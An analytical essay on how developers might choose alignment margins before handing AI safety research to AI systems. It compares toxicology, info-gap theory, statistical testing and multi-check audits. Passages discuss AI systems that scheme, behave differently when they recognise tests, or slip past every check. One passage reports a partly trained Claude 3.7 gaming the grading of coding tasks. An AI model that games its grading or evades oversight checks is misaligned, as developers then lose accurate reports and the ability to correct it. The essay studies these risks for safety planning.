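The uniform distribution has an upper bound, so a developer using it never needs a target above twice the median threshold. With the exponential distribution, greater safety requires a moderately higher target. With the Pareto distribution, cutting the risk to a tenth always requires raising the target tenfold. The Pareto distribution also has no finite average, so a developer couldn't set the target as a multiple of the average threshold.

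These multiples depend on the scale, as safety factors do, but the 1% target does not. If developers relabelled the scale, the distribution and the target would move together, and the same systems would pass.

For the threshold, a long tail seems at least as reasonable as a short one. If someone can't say whether a lineage will make thousands of important decisions or millions, their uncertainty about T spans orders of magnitude, because a thousand times as many decisions may require a failure rate a thousand times lower. Engineers also often have too little data to tell similar curves apart, but they have measurements from the middle of the distribution. No one has observed a value of T for a real handover, so even the median of 1,000 would be a matter of opinion.

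A developer who can't choose between curves can combine them. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) has a similar problem when it is unsure how widely chemicals differ in their effects. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* describes using a single distribution that includes the uncertainty about its own shape. This distribution is generally wider and requires a larger safety factor. The increase depends on how little risk the developer will accept. If a developer gives the exponential curve a 90% chance of being right and the Pareto curve 10%, the target for a 1% risk rises only from 6.6 to 7.9 times the median. For a 0.1% risk it rises from 10 to 50 times, because nearly all the remaining risk at that level comes from the Pareto curve.

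Laplace's principle of insufficient reason treats all values of T as equally likely. Sniedovich notes that it cannot be used on an unlimited scale, because no probability distribution is uniform over an infinite line. On a limited scale it is unreliable, because the result depends on how T is expressed. Suppose a developer is sure that T lies between 100 and 10,000 tasks per betrayal, and has a system that averages 5,000. If every value in that range is equally likely, the chance that the system meets the threshold is about 50%. The developer could equally well describe the range as 1 to 100 betrayals per 10,000 tasks, which puts the system at 2. If every value on this scale is equally likely, the chance rises to about 99%, although the two descriptions contain the same information.

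### A class of similar cases

A distribution is easier to defend if it comes from a record of similar cases. Toxicologists use such records to set limits for chemicals that nobody has tested.

Lehman and Fitzhugh, of the US Food and Drug Administration, are better known for a method that does require a test. They proposed that toxicologists take the dose of a chemical that had no harmful effect on animals in long-term studies and divide it by 100. According to *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment*, the number was arbitrary. Its users assumed it would cover the differences between animals and people, the differences among people, and the possible combined effects of the many foreign chemicals in food. In 1957 an expert committee of two United Nations agencies accepted it "in the absence of any evidence to the contrary".

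*Guidance on default values and uncertainty factors* (Hougaard Bennekou, Allende and colleagues, 2026) updated EFSA's rules in October 2026 but kept the default factor of 100, because it is used worldwide and any change would need international agreement. It recommends that EFSA convene an international group of experts to examine the factor's basis. It also advises assessors to use good data on the particular case, when available, rather than any default.

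The factor of 100 that toxicologists use may be arbitrary, but they divide a measured dose by it. The closest equivalent for AI would be the starting alignment of a weaker lineage of AI systems that had stayed aligned, plus an allowance for the difference between that lineage and the real one.

For a chemical with no such measurement, toxicologists can use the "threshold of toxicological concern", a daily intake below which harm is unlikely. *Guidance on the use of the Threshold of Toxicological Concern approach* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2019) explains how toxicologists derived it. For each of 613 tested chemicals, they took the lowest no-effect dose on record for the most sensitive species, sex and type of harm. If that dose came from a shorter study, they divided it by three. They then sorted the chemicals into three classes by asking 33 questions, mostly about chemical structure.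 For each class, they found the 5th percentile of the no-effect doses and divided it by 100.

The resulting limits are 30 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per day for chemicals with simple structures that the body breaks down easily, 9 for an intermediate class, and 1.5 for chemicals whose structure gives no reason to presume safety. An assessor who knows an untested chemical's structure and can estimate how much of it people eat can compare that intake with the limit for its class. If the intake is below the limit, the probability of harm is low; otherwise, the assessor has to use another method.

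This comes close to setting a margin without an estimate of the threshold, because nobody has measured the dose at which this chemical does harm. The missing information comes from the chemical's class, so the chemical has to belong in that class. Organophosphates, a group that includes many insecticides, would fall under the limit of 1.5. When toxicologists examined nerve poisons separately, they found that the corresponding dose for organophosphates was about ten times lower than for the others, and EFSA now applies a limit of 0.3. For chemicals that may damage DNA, the limit is 0.0025, 12,000 times lower than the highest limit. A limit based on the whole class would have been too high for these chemicals, and toxicologists knew this only because they had already tested some of them.

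The class also has to be large enough. The intermediate class contains 28 of the 613 chemicals. In 2012 EFSA's scientific committee recommended treating its members as part of the strictest of the three classes, though a later workshop restored the intermediate class for the time being. *Threshold of Toxicological Concern*, an update on cancer-causing chemicals that do not damage DNA, included only 18 chemicals with simple structures and set no separate limit for them, because the 5% mark would have depended on a single substance.

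For alignment, a class of this kind could let developers set a margin without knowing whether the tail is exponential or Pareto, which the tail calculation could not do. Suppose that researchers have found the thresholds of *n* types of AI system, and that the next type is a random draw from the same class. The chance that its threshold is higher than all the others is 1/(*n* + 1), whatever the shape of the distribution. With 19 known types, a developer who exceeds the highest threshold found so far runs a 5% risk of still falling short of the new one. With 99 known types, the risk is 1%.

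Researchers could try to build the class from small models. They would create lineages in which each model trains the next, start them at different levels of alignment, and record which ones drifted away over many generations. Finding a single threshold would take many lineages, and finding 99 would take a large research programme. A larger difficulty is that the system a developer wants to hand over to is more capable than all of these models, so it is not a random draw from their class, just as the first organophosphate tested was not a random draw from the chemicals tested before it.

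Ben-Haim describes a general reason to doubt such classes, which comes from the economist Shackle and the philosopher Popper. If what a system learns affects its behaviour, its future behaviour depends on discoveries that nobody has made yet, so laws drawn from its past behaviour may stop holding. Ben-Haim has people and societies in mind. The description fits a lineage of AI researchers at least as well, but it doesn't fit a chemical, which doesn't learn.

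Human institutions are another possible source of evidence. Founders choose successors, regents hand over to monarchs and professions train their own replacements, and historians know the outcomes of many of these arrangements. The record might suggest how often delegation fails and why. But nobody measured how aligned the founders were, so the record cannot show how much alignment was enough. Human successors are also seldom far more capable than the people who chose them.

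The small models look like the better choice, mainly because researchers could measure both their starting alignment and the outcome. The highest threshold found in them would still need an allowance for the jump in capability. Toxicologists make a comparable allowance when they extrapolate from rats to people, and they sometimes have human data to check it against. A developer would choose the allowance much as Lehman and Fitzhugh chose theirs, but would not have the decades of use that followed their choice.

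### Asking how wrong an estimate can be

Sometimes a developer has a rough estimate of T but no idea how far off it is. Ben-Haim devised info-gap theory for such cases. The developer works out how large the error could be before the plan fails, without estimating how likely an error is.

The method starts from the best estimate and surrounds it with increasingly wide ranges, each containing the one before. There is no largest range, because the analyst doesn't claim to know the worst case. The analyst also states what outcome would be acceptable. A plan's robustness is the size of the largest range in which every value still gives an acceptable outcome. Technion recommends preferring a plan that stays acceptable across a large range to one that fails after a small error.

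For a handover, let E be the estimate of the threshold. The ranges run from E − *h* to E + *h*, and the plan succeeds if A is at least T. The largest *h* for which it succeeds throughout the range is

robustness = A − E.

With A = 84 and E = 60, the developer's estimate can be 24 points too low before the handover fails. In this simple case, robustness is the margin measured from the estimate instead of the true threshold. If the developer measures errors as a proportion of the estimate, robustness is 84/60 − 1, or 40%, which is the estimated safety factor minus one.

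The approach is more useful for comparing plans. Suppose again that T = C + *k*, where C is capability and *k* is unknown. A stronger system has A = 84 and C = 60, so it is safe if *k* is at most 24. A weaker system has A = 78 and C = 45, so it is safe if *k* is at most 33. The developer can therefore tell, without estimating *k*, that the weaker system is at least as safe. The developer doesn't need to know the exact slope of the line either. If the threshold rises by *b* points for each point of capability, the weaker system has the larger margin whenever *b* is above 0.4. A developer who is sure that *b* is above 0.4 can choose between the systems, assuming both could do the work. Whether either system is safe enough still depends on *k*.

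Ben-Haim also argues, more generally, that people can often tell which option is more robust without knowing any probabilities, and that in many situations the more robust option is also more likely to succeed. As evidence, Ben-Haim cites signs of info-gap strategies in foraging animals and financial markets, where competition eliminates those who make bad bets. But competition can do this only because animals and investors make the same kinds of bet many times, and a first handover has no earlier rounds in which bad strategies could have been eliminated.

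Sniedovich argues that info-gap theory doesn't deal with severe uncertainty at all. He proved that its robustness calculation is a special case of Wald's maximin rule, applied to the neighbourhood of the estimate, and that the answer stays the same however far the full range of possibilities extends beyond that neighbourhood. In the handover example, the robustness is 24 points whether the possible thresholds go up to 90 or up to 9,000. When uncertainty is severe, the estimate is likely to be badly wrong, so searching only around it makes little sense.

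An investment example shows how much can depend on the estimate. Someone divides money between two assets and needs a return of at least 10. If the estimated returns are 16 and 14, the most robust choice is to put three fifths of the money into the asset with the higher estimate, which gives a robustness of about 7.2. If the estimates are 20 and 20, the most robust choice is an even split, with a robustness of about 14.1. Someone who knows nothing about the returns has no reason to prefer either pair of estimates, and so no reason to prefer either division. In Sniedovich's view, defenders of info-gap have to choose between relying on the estimate and calling the uncertainty severe, because if the estimate is good enough for its neighbourhood to matter, the uncertainty was not severe.

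Sniedovich (2012) continued the dispute in *Fooled by Local Robustness*, calling it incautious to treat this kind of measure as protection against severe uncertainty. Ben-Haim replied in the same issue that worst-case analysis and info-gap answer different questions. Worst-case analysis estimates how bad things can get, which requires a bound on the possible errors. Info-gap measures how much error a decision can tolerate, which people can work out without knowing a bound. The larger the tolerable error, the wider the range around the estimate in which confidence is justified. Ben-Haim adds that the analyst has to judge whether the tolerable error is large.

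Ben-Haim is right that the question has an answer when no bound is known, and the answer can be useful, as when a developer learns that a plan fails if the estimate is off by 2 points. But deciding what counts as a large tolerance brings back the original problem. A tolerance of 24 points is comforting only to someone who thinks a larger error is unlikely, and that person already has a rough upper bound on T, or at least some view of its tail. Sniedovich (2013), in *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making*, approvingly quotes Hayes and colleagues, who asked users of the theory to argue why it should give insight in their particular situation, instead of just asserting that it handles severe and unbounded uncertainty. For a handover, that argument would have to explain why the search should be centred on the estimate of T.

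### Rules that leave the threshold out

Some safety rules mention no threshold. British law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". This usually means that an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes, an interpretation that comes from the Court of Appeal's decision in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949).

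A developer who followed this rule would keep raising A until the next improvement would cost far more than it was worth. Judging that requires knowing how much risk the improvement removes. Raising A from 80 to 86 helps only if T lies between 80 and 86. If T is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 90, as in the earlier example, those six points remove 15 percentage points of risk. If T is certain to be either below 70 or above 90, they remove none. The developer therefore doesn't have to estimate the whole tail, but does have to estimate, for each improvement, the probability that T lies in the range it covers.

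Following the rule also doesn't guarantee that the remaining risk is acceptable. A developer might take every practicable precaution and still have a 40% chance of falling short of the threshold. British regulators combine the rule with an upper limit on risk, which they normally don't allow anyone to exceed, whatever the benefits. A developer who adopted such a limit would again need to estimate the whole tail of the probability distribution for the threshold.

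Greenblatt proposes something similar for developers who have to hand over in a hurry. They probably won't be confident of reaching any level that could plausibly be sufficient, so aiming to make the system as good as possible may guide them better than a target would. This approach also suits their evidence, because Greenblatt expects behavioural tests to give a decent signal about which methods work better, but not high assurance that the result is good enough.

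Doing as well as possible gives no indication of when to stop, and for this Greenblatt uses the "indifference point", the point at which the developer's best guess is that handing over is better than the alternatives. The alternatives might include waiting, keeping people in charge of the work, or trying to arrange a pause. In the simplest version, a handover succeeds if A is at least T, and the best alternative succeeds with probability *q*. The developer should then hand over once

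the probability that T is at most A is greater than *q*.

If T is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 90 and *q* is 50%, the indifference point is A = 70. If time runs short and *q* falls to 20%, the indifference point falls to 58, where the handover has an 80% chance of failing, the same as before time ran short. Greenblatt warns that the indifference point might eventually become extremely risky in this way.

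The rule is also somewhat circular, as Greenblatt acknowledges, because the alternatives depend partly on what the developer can persuade other people to do. Governments and rival companies might agree to slow down if a developer with *q* at 20% showed them convincing evidence that the handover was likely to fail. If that raised *q* to 60%, the indifference point would rise from 58 to 74, so the developer can't treat *q* as fixed when deciding whether to publish the evidence.

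Both sides of the comparison require estimates. For the alternatives, the developer has to judge how long rivals will take, how likely a pause is and how much further work would improve the system. For the handover, Greenblatt puts the chance of success at perhaps above 90%, with about a month's lead over outside dangers. But this figure assumes a good starting point, so it applies only after the developer has decided that A is high enough. Greenblatt also expects that developers will have to guess how to divide their lead between improving the first system and leaving time for the AI systems to work afterwards.

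Even so, finding the indifference point can take much less knowledge of the threshold than applying a fixed limit on risk. When *q* is 50%, the developer only has to judge whether A is above the median of T, and people who disagree completely about the tail may agree about the median. The tail matters more as *q* rises. At 90%, the indifference point is 3.3 times the median under the exponential distribution and 5 times under the Pareto distribution, and at 99% it is 6.6 and 50 times. Developers with poor alternatives can therefore act on a rough idea of T, while those who could safely wait need to know much more about it before a handover makes sense.

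## Aiming far above any plausible threshold, or lowering the threshold

A developer who can safely wait could try to make the first system so well aligned that it exceeds any plausible threshold, but choosing that target still requires an estimate of T. A developer who says that 95 is above any plausible threshold is using 95 as an upper bound on T. Another developer, who takes thresholds of 99 seriously, would aim higher under the same plan. If "implausible" means that T has less than a 1% chance of being that high, the target again depends on the tail of T's distribution.

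A very high target is useful only if there is reason to think the threshold lies below it. The reason might be a comparison with people, a design that stays safe however powerful the system becomes, or a lineage of AI systems so reliable that it never has to correct itself.

### The judgement of top human experts

Greenblatt of Redwood Research suggests that the first system should be competitive with top human safety researchers in ability and judgement, and should try about as hard as they would. It should also accept modification and shutdown through an official channel, and it shouldn't seek power for its own ends. It should still endorse these traits after it has had time to reflect on itself and its situation. It eventually has to keep them through work that would take people decades, but several years' worth may be enough at the start, because the system could use some of that work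 to make itself reliable for longer.

This upper bound relies on the earlier comparison with a group of virtuous safety researchers. Greenblatt guesses that the standard is high enough, and it may be higher than necessary. The target is therefore within the range of plausible thresholds, and a developer who wants to be far above that range needs a stricter target.

Developers might be able to build AI systems that exceed human experts in some respects. Greenblatt thinks they could try to train a system to forecast better than people, to be well calibrated (so that things it considers 80% likely happen about 80% of the time) and to avoid motivated reasoning. They could also compare different ways of weighing evidence by working out what each would have predicted in a given situation. This should reduce honest mistakes, although Greenblatt worries that such a system might be easier for an adversary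 to mislead.

Developers would struggle to tell whether a system meets any standard, because some of the work it would do, such as building a smarter AI system or urging a government to act, is too risky or costly to use as a test.

### Safety at any level of power

In *Omnipotence test for AI safety* (2016), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a much stricter standard. Under this standard, a well-designed AI system should behave well or fail safely, for instance by pausing to ask its users, even if it suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome it chose. If its designers can predict that it might do harm with that much power, they should treat this as a bug, even if they expect it never to have such power.

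A system that meets this standard would be safe at every level of capability, so its developer doesn't need to know C or k, which set the alignment floor in the earlier chart (T = C + k). Otherwise, because that floor rises with capability, the developer has to know how capable the system is and will become. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can be extremely confident about the limits of an advanced system's power.

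For example, programmers might plan to watch for sudden gains in ability and press a pause button. The plan fails if a gain comes faster than they can react. Yudkowsky would have the system detect the gain and pause itself until someone approves it. He compares this to NASA finding that a rocket's software would crash if four planets lined up. The engineers would fix the software even if the planets weren't due to line up for a hundred years, because the crash would show that the program handled some general case wrongly.

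*AI safety mindset*, a related article, cites OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system whose developers treat every crash as a security flaw. The article grants that such strictness might be a poor use of effort for a word processor, but recommends it where failure would be catastrophic and developers can't wait for things to break before fixing them, conditions that fairly describe a handover.

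But nobody can make a system all-powerful to see what it does, so designers would have to predict the result from their understanding of the system. Yudkowsky wrote about programmers who choose what code to write, whereas developers today train most of a system's behaviour into it and can't reliably determine that behaviour by inspecting the finished network.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) argues that the standard is also higher than it needs to be. A system has to act corrigibly only in the setting where people use it and on the tasks they give it. An image classifier can be reliable enough for real use even if someone could alter a picture to fool it. In his view, a system that follows instructions and refuses to go rogue can have many more flaws than one trusted to optimise the whole future without correction.

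That reply is strong for a system with a limited job but weaker for a handover, because the system must then build more capable successors in situations its developers haven't foreseen. Carlsmith is most optimistic about systems of intermediate capability, and considers it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human systems with strange motives to turn down opportunities for power.

The standard may also take too long to meet. One commenter on *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* agreed that a safety approach that survives an unexpected jump in capability would be desirable, but thought it would take a lot more time and effort, which developers might not have.

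Handovers pose a further difficulty because they need a system that is safe while it keeps working. Pausing counts as failing safely, so a system that stops after every gain in ability and waits for a person's approval does well by that standard, but it hands the work back to people at every step.

### Reliability without self-correction

If every generation stays faithful without repair, it doesn't matter whether there is a basin of attraction or where its edge lies. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, worked towards a standard of this kind. They wanted to avoid a significant separate chance of catastrophic failure at each self-modification, since even small chances add up over many steps. They considered statistical testing unsuitable for modifications that could cause a catastrophe, and looked to something like mathematical proof. If a proof's axioms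 are true, relying on it again at the next step adds no significant new risk.

Their results were for simplified agents that reason by logic, and left open how an agent that reasons with probabilities should approve changes to itself. A developer would also need to recheck any guarantee each time the system revises the mechanism by which it improves itself, as *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* points out.

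An invented example shows how much a developer would have to demonstrate by testing alone. Suppose that 20 successive generations must all stay faithful with a probability of 99%, and that nothing repairs a failure. If each generation has the same independent chance of failing, *f*, then

(1 − *f*)²⁰ = 0.99,

which makes *f* about 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000.

To show that a failure rate is this low, the developer can use the rule of three, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. If *n* patients, where *n* is above 30, have had an operation without a certain complication, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is 3/*n*. The rule works because, at a failure rate of *f*, the probability of no failures in *n* independent trials is about e^(−*fn*), which is 5% when *fn* is about 3. An upper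 limit of 0.05% therefore requires 6,000 trials without a failure. Each trial has to be a whole generation building and aligning its successor, so the developer would need the equivalent of 300 complete lineages.

A system also has to be much better than required to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate is exactly 0.05%, it will get through 6,000 trials without a failure only 5% of the time. For a 90% chance of passing, its failure rate has to be about 1 in 57,000, nearly 30 times lower. A developer willing to allow one failure would need about 9,400 trials.

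Some statisticians would call 6,000 too pessimistic. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper 95% limits may backfire when people choose them to be conservative and then use them in further calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism compounds when people combine probabilities found this way. A developer could instead average over all possible failure rates. If they at first treat every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, about 2,000 clean trials give a 99% chance that the next 20 generations all stay faithful. Jeffreys' prior, another standard starting assumption, cuts the number to about 1,000. The first paper recommends basing the starting assumption on the information available, but for a handover there is very little.

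Whether the trials are independent matters much more than whether there are 1,000 or 6,000 of them. Suppose 6,000 trials consist of 60 situations, each repeated 100 times, and the system always does the same thing in the same situation. The developer then has only 60 trials' worth of evidence, so the upper limit on the failure rate is 5%, and the chance that all 20 generations stay faithful could be as low as 36%. Real trials are likely to overlap to some extent, because developers would probably reuse the same base model, training methods and test scenarios.

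Dependence between generations can instead keep the risk from building up. If one hidden flaw causes every failure, a lineage that starts without it is safe throughout. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff hoped to get a similar benefit from proofs, by concentrating the risk in the axioms.

The number of generations is also unknown, and the amount of testing rises in proportion to it:

| Generations that must all stay faithful | Allowed chance of failure in each | Trials needed without a failure |
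|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.05% | 6,000 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.001% | 300,000 |

If the lineage has no last generation, any constant chance of failure per generation eventually leads to a failure, so the chance would have to keep falling. If it were 0.5% in the first generation and halved each time, the total chance of failure would never reach 1%.

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, studied whether a safety gate that accepts or rejects each change a system proposes to itself could keep the total risk finite while letting through an unlimited number of improvements. One kind of gate classifies changes as safe or unsafe by their features. Because some safe changes look like unsafe ones, making this gate stricter to lower the risk also makes it reject more good changes. Scrivens proved that such a gate cannot meet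 both requirements if its rate of wrongly accepting unsafe changes falls as a power of the number of steps. The proof does not cover some slower schedules, but even then the gate lets very little through. In one example with a million proposed changes, where the rates of wrong acceptance may add up to no more than 1, it could accept about 87 improvements, compared with about 500,000 for a gate that proved each change safe.

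A gate that relies on proof avoids the limit, but the simplest version in Scrivens accepts only changes within a certain radius. Calculating that radius requires knowing the distance to the nearest unsafe region, which for a handover is the margin the developer was trying to find.

The chance of failure might also rise over time. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) concludes from a theoretical model that an agent that optimises imperfectly can lose its alignment exponentially fast as it modifies itself, while an agent that merely lacks knowledge does not. In the example, if the chance of failure starts at 0.05% and grows by 20% per generation, the chance that all 20 generations stay faithful is about 91%, compared with 99% if the chance of failure stays at 0.05%.

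Finally, the rule of three only works if a system behaves the same way in trials as in use. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that the system recognises tests and misbehaves only outside them. A system with this flaw would pass all 6,000 trials. If a system without it has an even chance of passing them all, then a pass raises the probability of the flaw from 5% to about 9.5%. Greenblatt notes that a system may also behave differently in an obvious test for reasons other than deception. Greenblatt's plan for testing the first system assumes that developers have already dealt with both problems.

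### Handing over to weaker systems

Since a very high target is hard to verify, developers may do better to choose a handover that requires less alignment. Greenblatt thinks it is safest to hand over to systems only a bit above the minimum capability for automating safety research and strategy, and probably no smarter than top human experts. If T = C + k, each point of capability that developers forgo lowers the threshold by a point. Greenblatt also expects weaker systems to be less likely to scheme and less able to take over. A handover at capability 45 would be closer than one at 60 to any rehearsals developers had run at 30.

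Weaker systems could still be fast. Greenblatt suggests that a system about as smart as top experts might run more than 30 times as fast as people. A more capable one might do the work 500 times as fast instead of 20 times. But people would need at least a few months to prepare a safe handover, and the extra speed afterwards would not shorten that preparation. The first systems could also take their time deciding whether to build something more capable.

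The minimum capability is also unknown. If developers think it is about 50 but could be wrong by 10 points, they may have to hand over at 60 to be confident that the system can do the work, which reduces their margin by up to 10 points.

The minimum capability for a handover may also be dangerously high. Some safety research offers very little data to learn from, so it might require a system that learns from limited experience as efficiently as top human experts. Such a system could train on far more data than a person sees in a lifetime, so it might quickly become superhuman in most fields. Greenblatt guesses that a handover doesn't require this ability, but isn't confident, and says the possibility that it does makes the whole plan look substantially less attractive.

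Even if the first system has low capability, its successors will be more capable. If the minimum alignment they need rises with their capability, each generation must be better aligned than the last, and a weaker first system is less able to achieve that. But it has more room to fail safely, at least while people can still contain it, and this seems to me the better reason to start with low capability.

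Developers may not follow the advice. Greenblatt worries that they will keep increasing capability, possibly using safety as an excuse, and put off preparing for a handover because it sounds more frightening than building a more powerful model.

### Handing over some tasks and keeping others

Developers could also trust AI systems fully with some tasks while controlling them or checking their work on others. Greenblatt gives the example of systems that are safe to rely on for everything except strategic choices. People could make those choices until a later system was good enough to make them. The earlier systems would then need less alignment, because they would have fewer ways to cause a disaster and people would still correct some of their mistakes.

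How much the threshold falls when people keep some tasks for themselves depends on whether those tasks are really separate from the ones given to AI systems. A system that designs alignment tests may make no strategic decisions itself, but people will rely on its tests when they make strategic decisions. If the system has built a blind spot into the tests, leaving the final decision to people does little good. Greenblatt is unsure whether reserving the highest-level strategic decisions for people would noticeably lower the standard the systems have to meet.

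A good record on the first tasks may also be misleading. Developers will begin with work they can check, such as fixing software or running experiments. The work they hand over last will include open-ended research and strategy, where they can't easily tell a good answer from a bad one. A system might do the first kind of work faithfully for years without showing how it would do the second.

Human work would also become a bottleneck, so Greenblatt recommends relying fully on the systems once they are well inside the Basin of Good Deference. Developers in a rush might go from little trust to full trust so suddenly that a partial handover would hardly be a separate stage.

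### Giving the first systems more time

A system that falls somewhat short of the ideal may still succeed if it can work slowly. Its developers could tell it to do much more safety work before each increase in capability, or have many copies check each result. Both precautions take time, which rival projects or other outside dangers may cut short. Greenblatt therefore treats the lead time developers give the first systems as partly interchangeable with their quality.

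The lead has to cover the extra work of keeping alignment and judgement ahead of capability, which Greenblatt calls a tax. It could be negligible if, before the handover, researchers find methods that work at any scale, or it could take ten times as much effort as improving capability. The systems might also gain time, for instance by helping to arrange agreements between countries or by giving their safety methods to rival developers.

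Greenblatt estimates a better than 90% chance of success, given a good start and about a month's lead. The estimate is an opinion, written with a question mark, and isn't based on a calculation or any record of handovers. A system running at 50 times human speed would do about four years' work in that month. But if the chance of a good start is 60% and the chance of success afterwards is 90%, the chance of both is only 54%.

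More time helps only if the systems use it well. As Greenblatt acknowledges, extra caution does nothing about scheming or sufficiently bad judgement. A system below the threshold may use the time to build more generations of AI systems, each further from what its developers wanted.

### Several independent checks

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes that developers rely on many safeguards, none of which has to be reliable alone. Developers would train a model by ordinary methods and then audit it in several ways, such as searching its internal workings for signs of deception and trying to provoke it into misbehaving. If they found a warning sign, they would look for its approximate cause, rewind the training as far as necessary and try again until the warning signs stopped. If the model kept failing in the same way, they would change plans. They would keep monitoring the model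 after deployment.

This relaxes the standard for the training method more than the standard for the finished system. Developers need a method that produces a sufficiently aligned system within a reasonable number of attempts, not necessarily the first, and checks that can detect when it has succeeded. In a small example that Anthropic reports from its own work, tests of partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 showed signs that the model was gaming the grading of coding tasks, and the company partly corrected this by adjusting its training.

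The proposal predicts that about half a dozen checks could catch any dangerously misaligned system of roughly human-expert ability. Suppose each of six checks misses such a system 20% of the time. If the misses are independent, the chance that all six miss it is 0.2⁶, or about 1 in 16,000. But if there is also a 5% chance that the system has a property that defeats every check, the chance of missing it rises to slightly over 5%, about 800 times higher. A seventh check of the same sort would then make almost no difference.

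Checks can fail together if they all depend on the same wrong idea of what misalignment looks like, or on behaviour that changes whenever the system recognises a test. A system that wanted to deceive its developers would also look for a way past every check. Anthropic calls the checks only "largely" independent and suggests studying deliberately misaligned models to learn where they might fail together.

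Repeating the process creates a further risk, because developers keep the first system that passes. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of producing an aligned system that passes and a 1% chance of producing a misaligned one that passes. The system they accept then has a 1 in 11 chance of being misaligned, or about 9%. If alignment is harder and the first chance is only 0.1%, the risk rises to 10 in 11, or about 91%, even though the checks are just as good at catching misaligned systems. Anthropic recognises that the size of this problem depends on how likely misalignment was at the start. It thinks developers with excellent and varied checks could perhaps repeat the process thousands of times without weakening the checks much, but that with only two or three checks, even a few repetitions could lead to failure.

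The approach also works only up to some level of capability. A system much better than people at reasoning about AI safety might get around the checks in ways no human tester would have thought of. Anthropic hopes that earlier, roughly human-level systems will by then be doing much of the safety research. Bumpers therefore fit well with a handover at low capability, but after the handover AI systems would have to design the checks for their successors. Developers who rely on bumpers also largely give up on making highly confident, principled arguments that a system is safe.

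Developers can at least test the checks as a set. Anthropic recommends giving a team of researchers full knowledge of the checks and asking it to build a misaligned model that passes them all. If the team succeeds, the checks are inadequate. If it fails, developers have only indirect evidence of safety, because there are far more ways for a model to be misaligned than any team can try.

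## Approaching an unknown threshold in small steps

A developer could raise capability in small steps, checking after each one that nothing had gone wrong, instead of choosing a safe level in advance. This is a cautious approach to some dangers, but not to all. Economists who study aquifers, rivers and the climate have worked on a very similar problem since the 1970s, and in some of their models five small steps can be exactly as dangerous as one large one.

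### What a survived step reveals

In 1976 the economist Murray Kemp asked how someone should eat a cake of unknown size. The cake stands for something like an oil deposit. Each bite shows only that the cake was at least as large as the amount eaten so far, and its owner learns the full size only when it runs out. *How to eat a cake of unknown size* (Kumar, 2005) analysed the problem using the hazard rate, which measures how likely the cake is to run out with the next small bite, given that it has lasted so far.

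How the hazard changes as the owner eats depends on their initial beliefs about the cake's size. If they think the size has a maximum, the hazard normally rises, and Kumar shows that they should eat more and more slowly. If they think the size follows an exponential distribution, the hazard stays constant. With a long-tailed distribution like the Pareto, the hazard eventually falls, so each further bite makes the next one look safer. Kumar considers a falling hazard unrealistic for a finite resource. An AI developer may have no reason to rule one out, but their growing confidence would then come partly from the distribution they chose at the start.

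*Endangered Species and Natural Resource Exploitation* (Tsur and Zemel, 1994) studies a river that supplies farms and supports a species of fish. The fish die out if the water falls below a critical level, which nobody knows. Each time the river reaches a new low and the fish survive, people learn that the critical level is lower still. They learn nothing new about the critical level when the river returns to a level it has already reached.

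Tsur and Zemel found a range of water levels at which the best plan is to keep the river at its current level. Within this range, taking more water puts the fish at risk, and the expected loss outweighs the benefit of the water. Taking less gives up water without making the fish safer, since they have already survived at the current level. If the river starts above the range, the best plan is to draw it down to the upper edge and stop. A higher penalty for extinction raises that edge, so the drawdown stops sooner.

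For AI, the closest equivalent to drawing down the river is raising capability. The critical level corresponds to the capability ceiling, which is the most capability that is safe at a given level of alignment. The analogy is imperfect because capability is harder to measure than a river's level, and because the ceiling rises when alignment improves, while the critical level in the model never moves. The examples below therefore hold alignment fixed and increase capability in steps.

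### The same risk in one step or five

Suppose the ceiling is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 10, and a developer wants to go from 0 to 5. Going there in a single step has a 50% chance of crossing the ceiling. If the developer takes five steps of one point each, the first has a 10% chance of crossing it. If the first step doesn't cross it, the ceiling must lie between 1 and 10, so the second step has a 1 in 9 chance of crossing it.

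| Step | Where the ceiling may still lie | Risk of this step | Total risk so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 10 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 to 2 | 1 to 10 | 11% | 20% |
| 2 to 3 | 2 to 10 | 12.5% | 30% |
| 3 to 4 | 3 to 10 | 14% | 40% |
| 4 to 5 | 4 to 10 | 17% | 50% |

The total is the same, even for a thousand steps. *The Economics of Tipping Points* (Li, Crépin and Lindahl, 2024) describes a climate model that uses this arithmetic for an unknown temperature threshold. The model comes from *Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014), where allowing for tipping points lowered the optimal peak temperature by up to 0.5°C in simulations.

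Small steps give the developer four chances to stop along the way, but a developer who would want to stop at 3 could have planned a single step to 3. The developer continues only if nothing has happened, and at 0 they could already work out everything they would know at 3 in that case.

In *Threatening thresholds*, Diekert (2017) proved a general result of this kind. In his main example, people draw water from a reservoir that seawater will permanently ruin if they take more than some unknown amount in one year. He calls their learning "affirmative", because each increase reveals only whether the new level is safe. A single user should then experiment at most once. If they leave the level unchanged this year, they learn nothing, so any increase worth making next year is worth making now. The total risk of reaching a given higher level is the same however many steps they take, and a single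 step gives them the extra water sooner.

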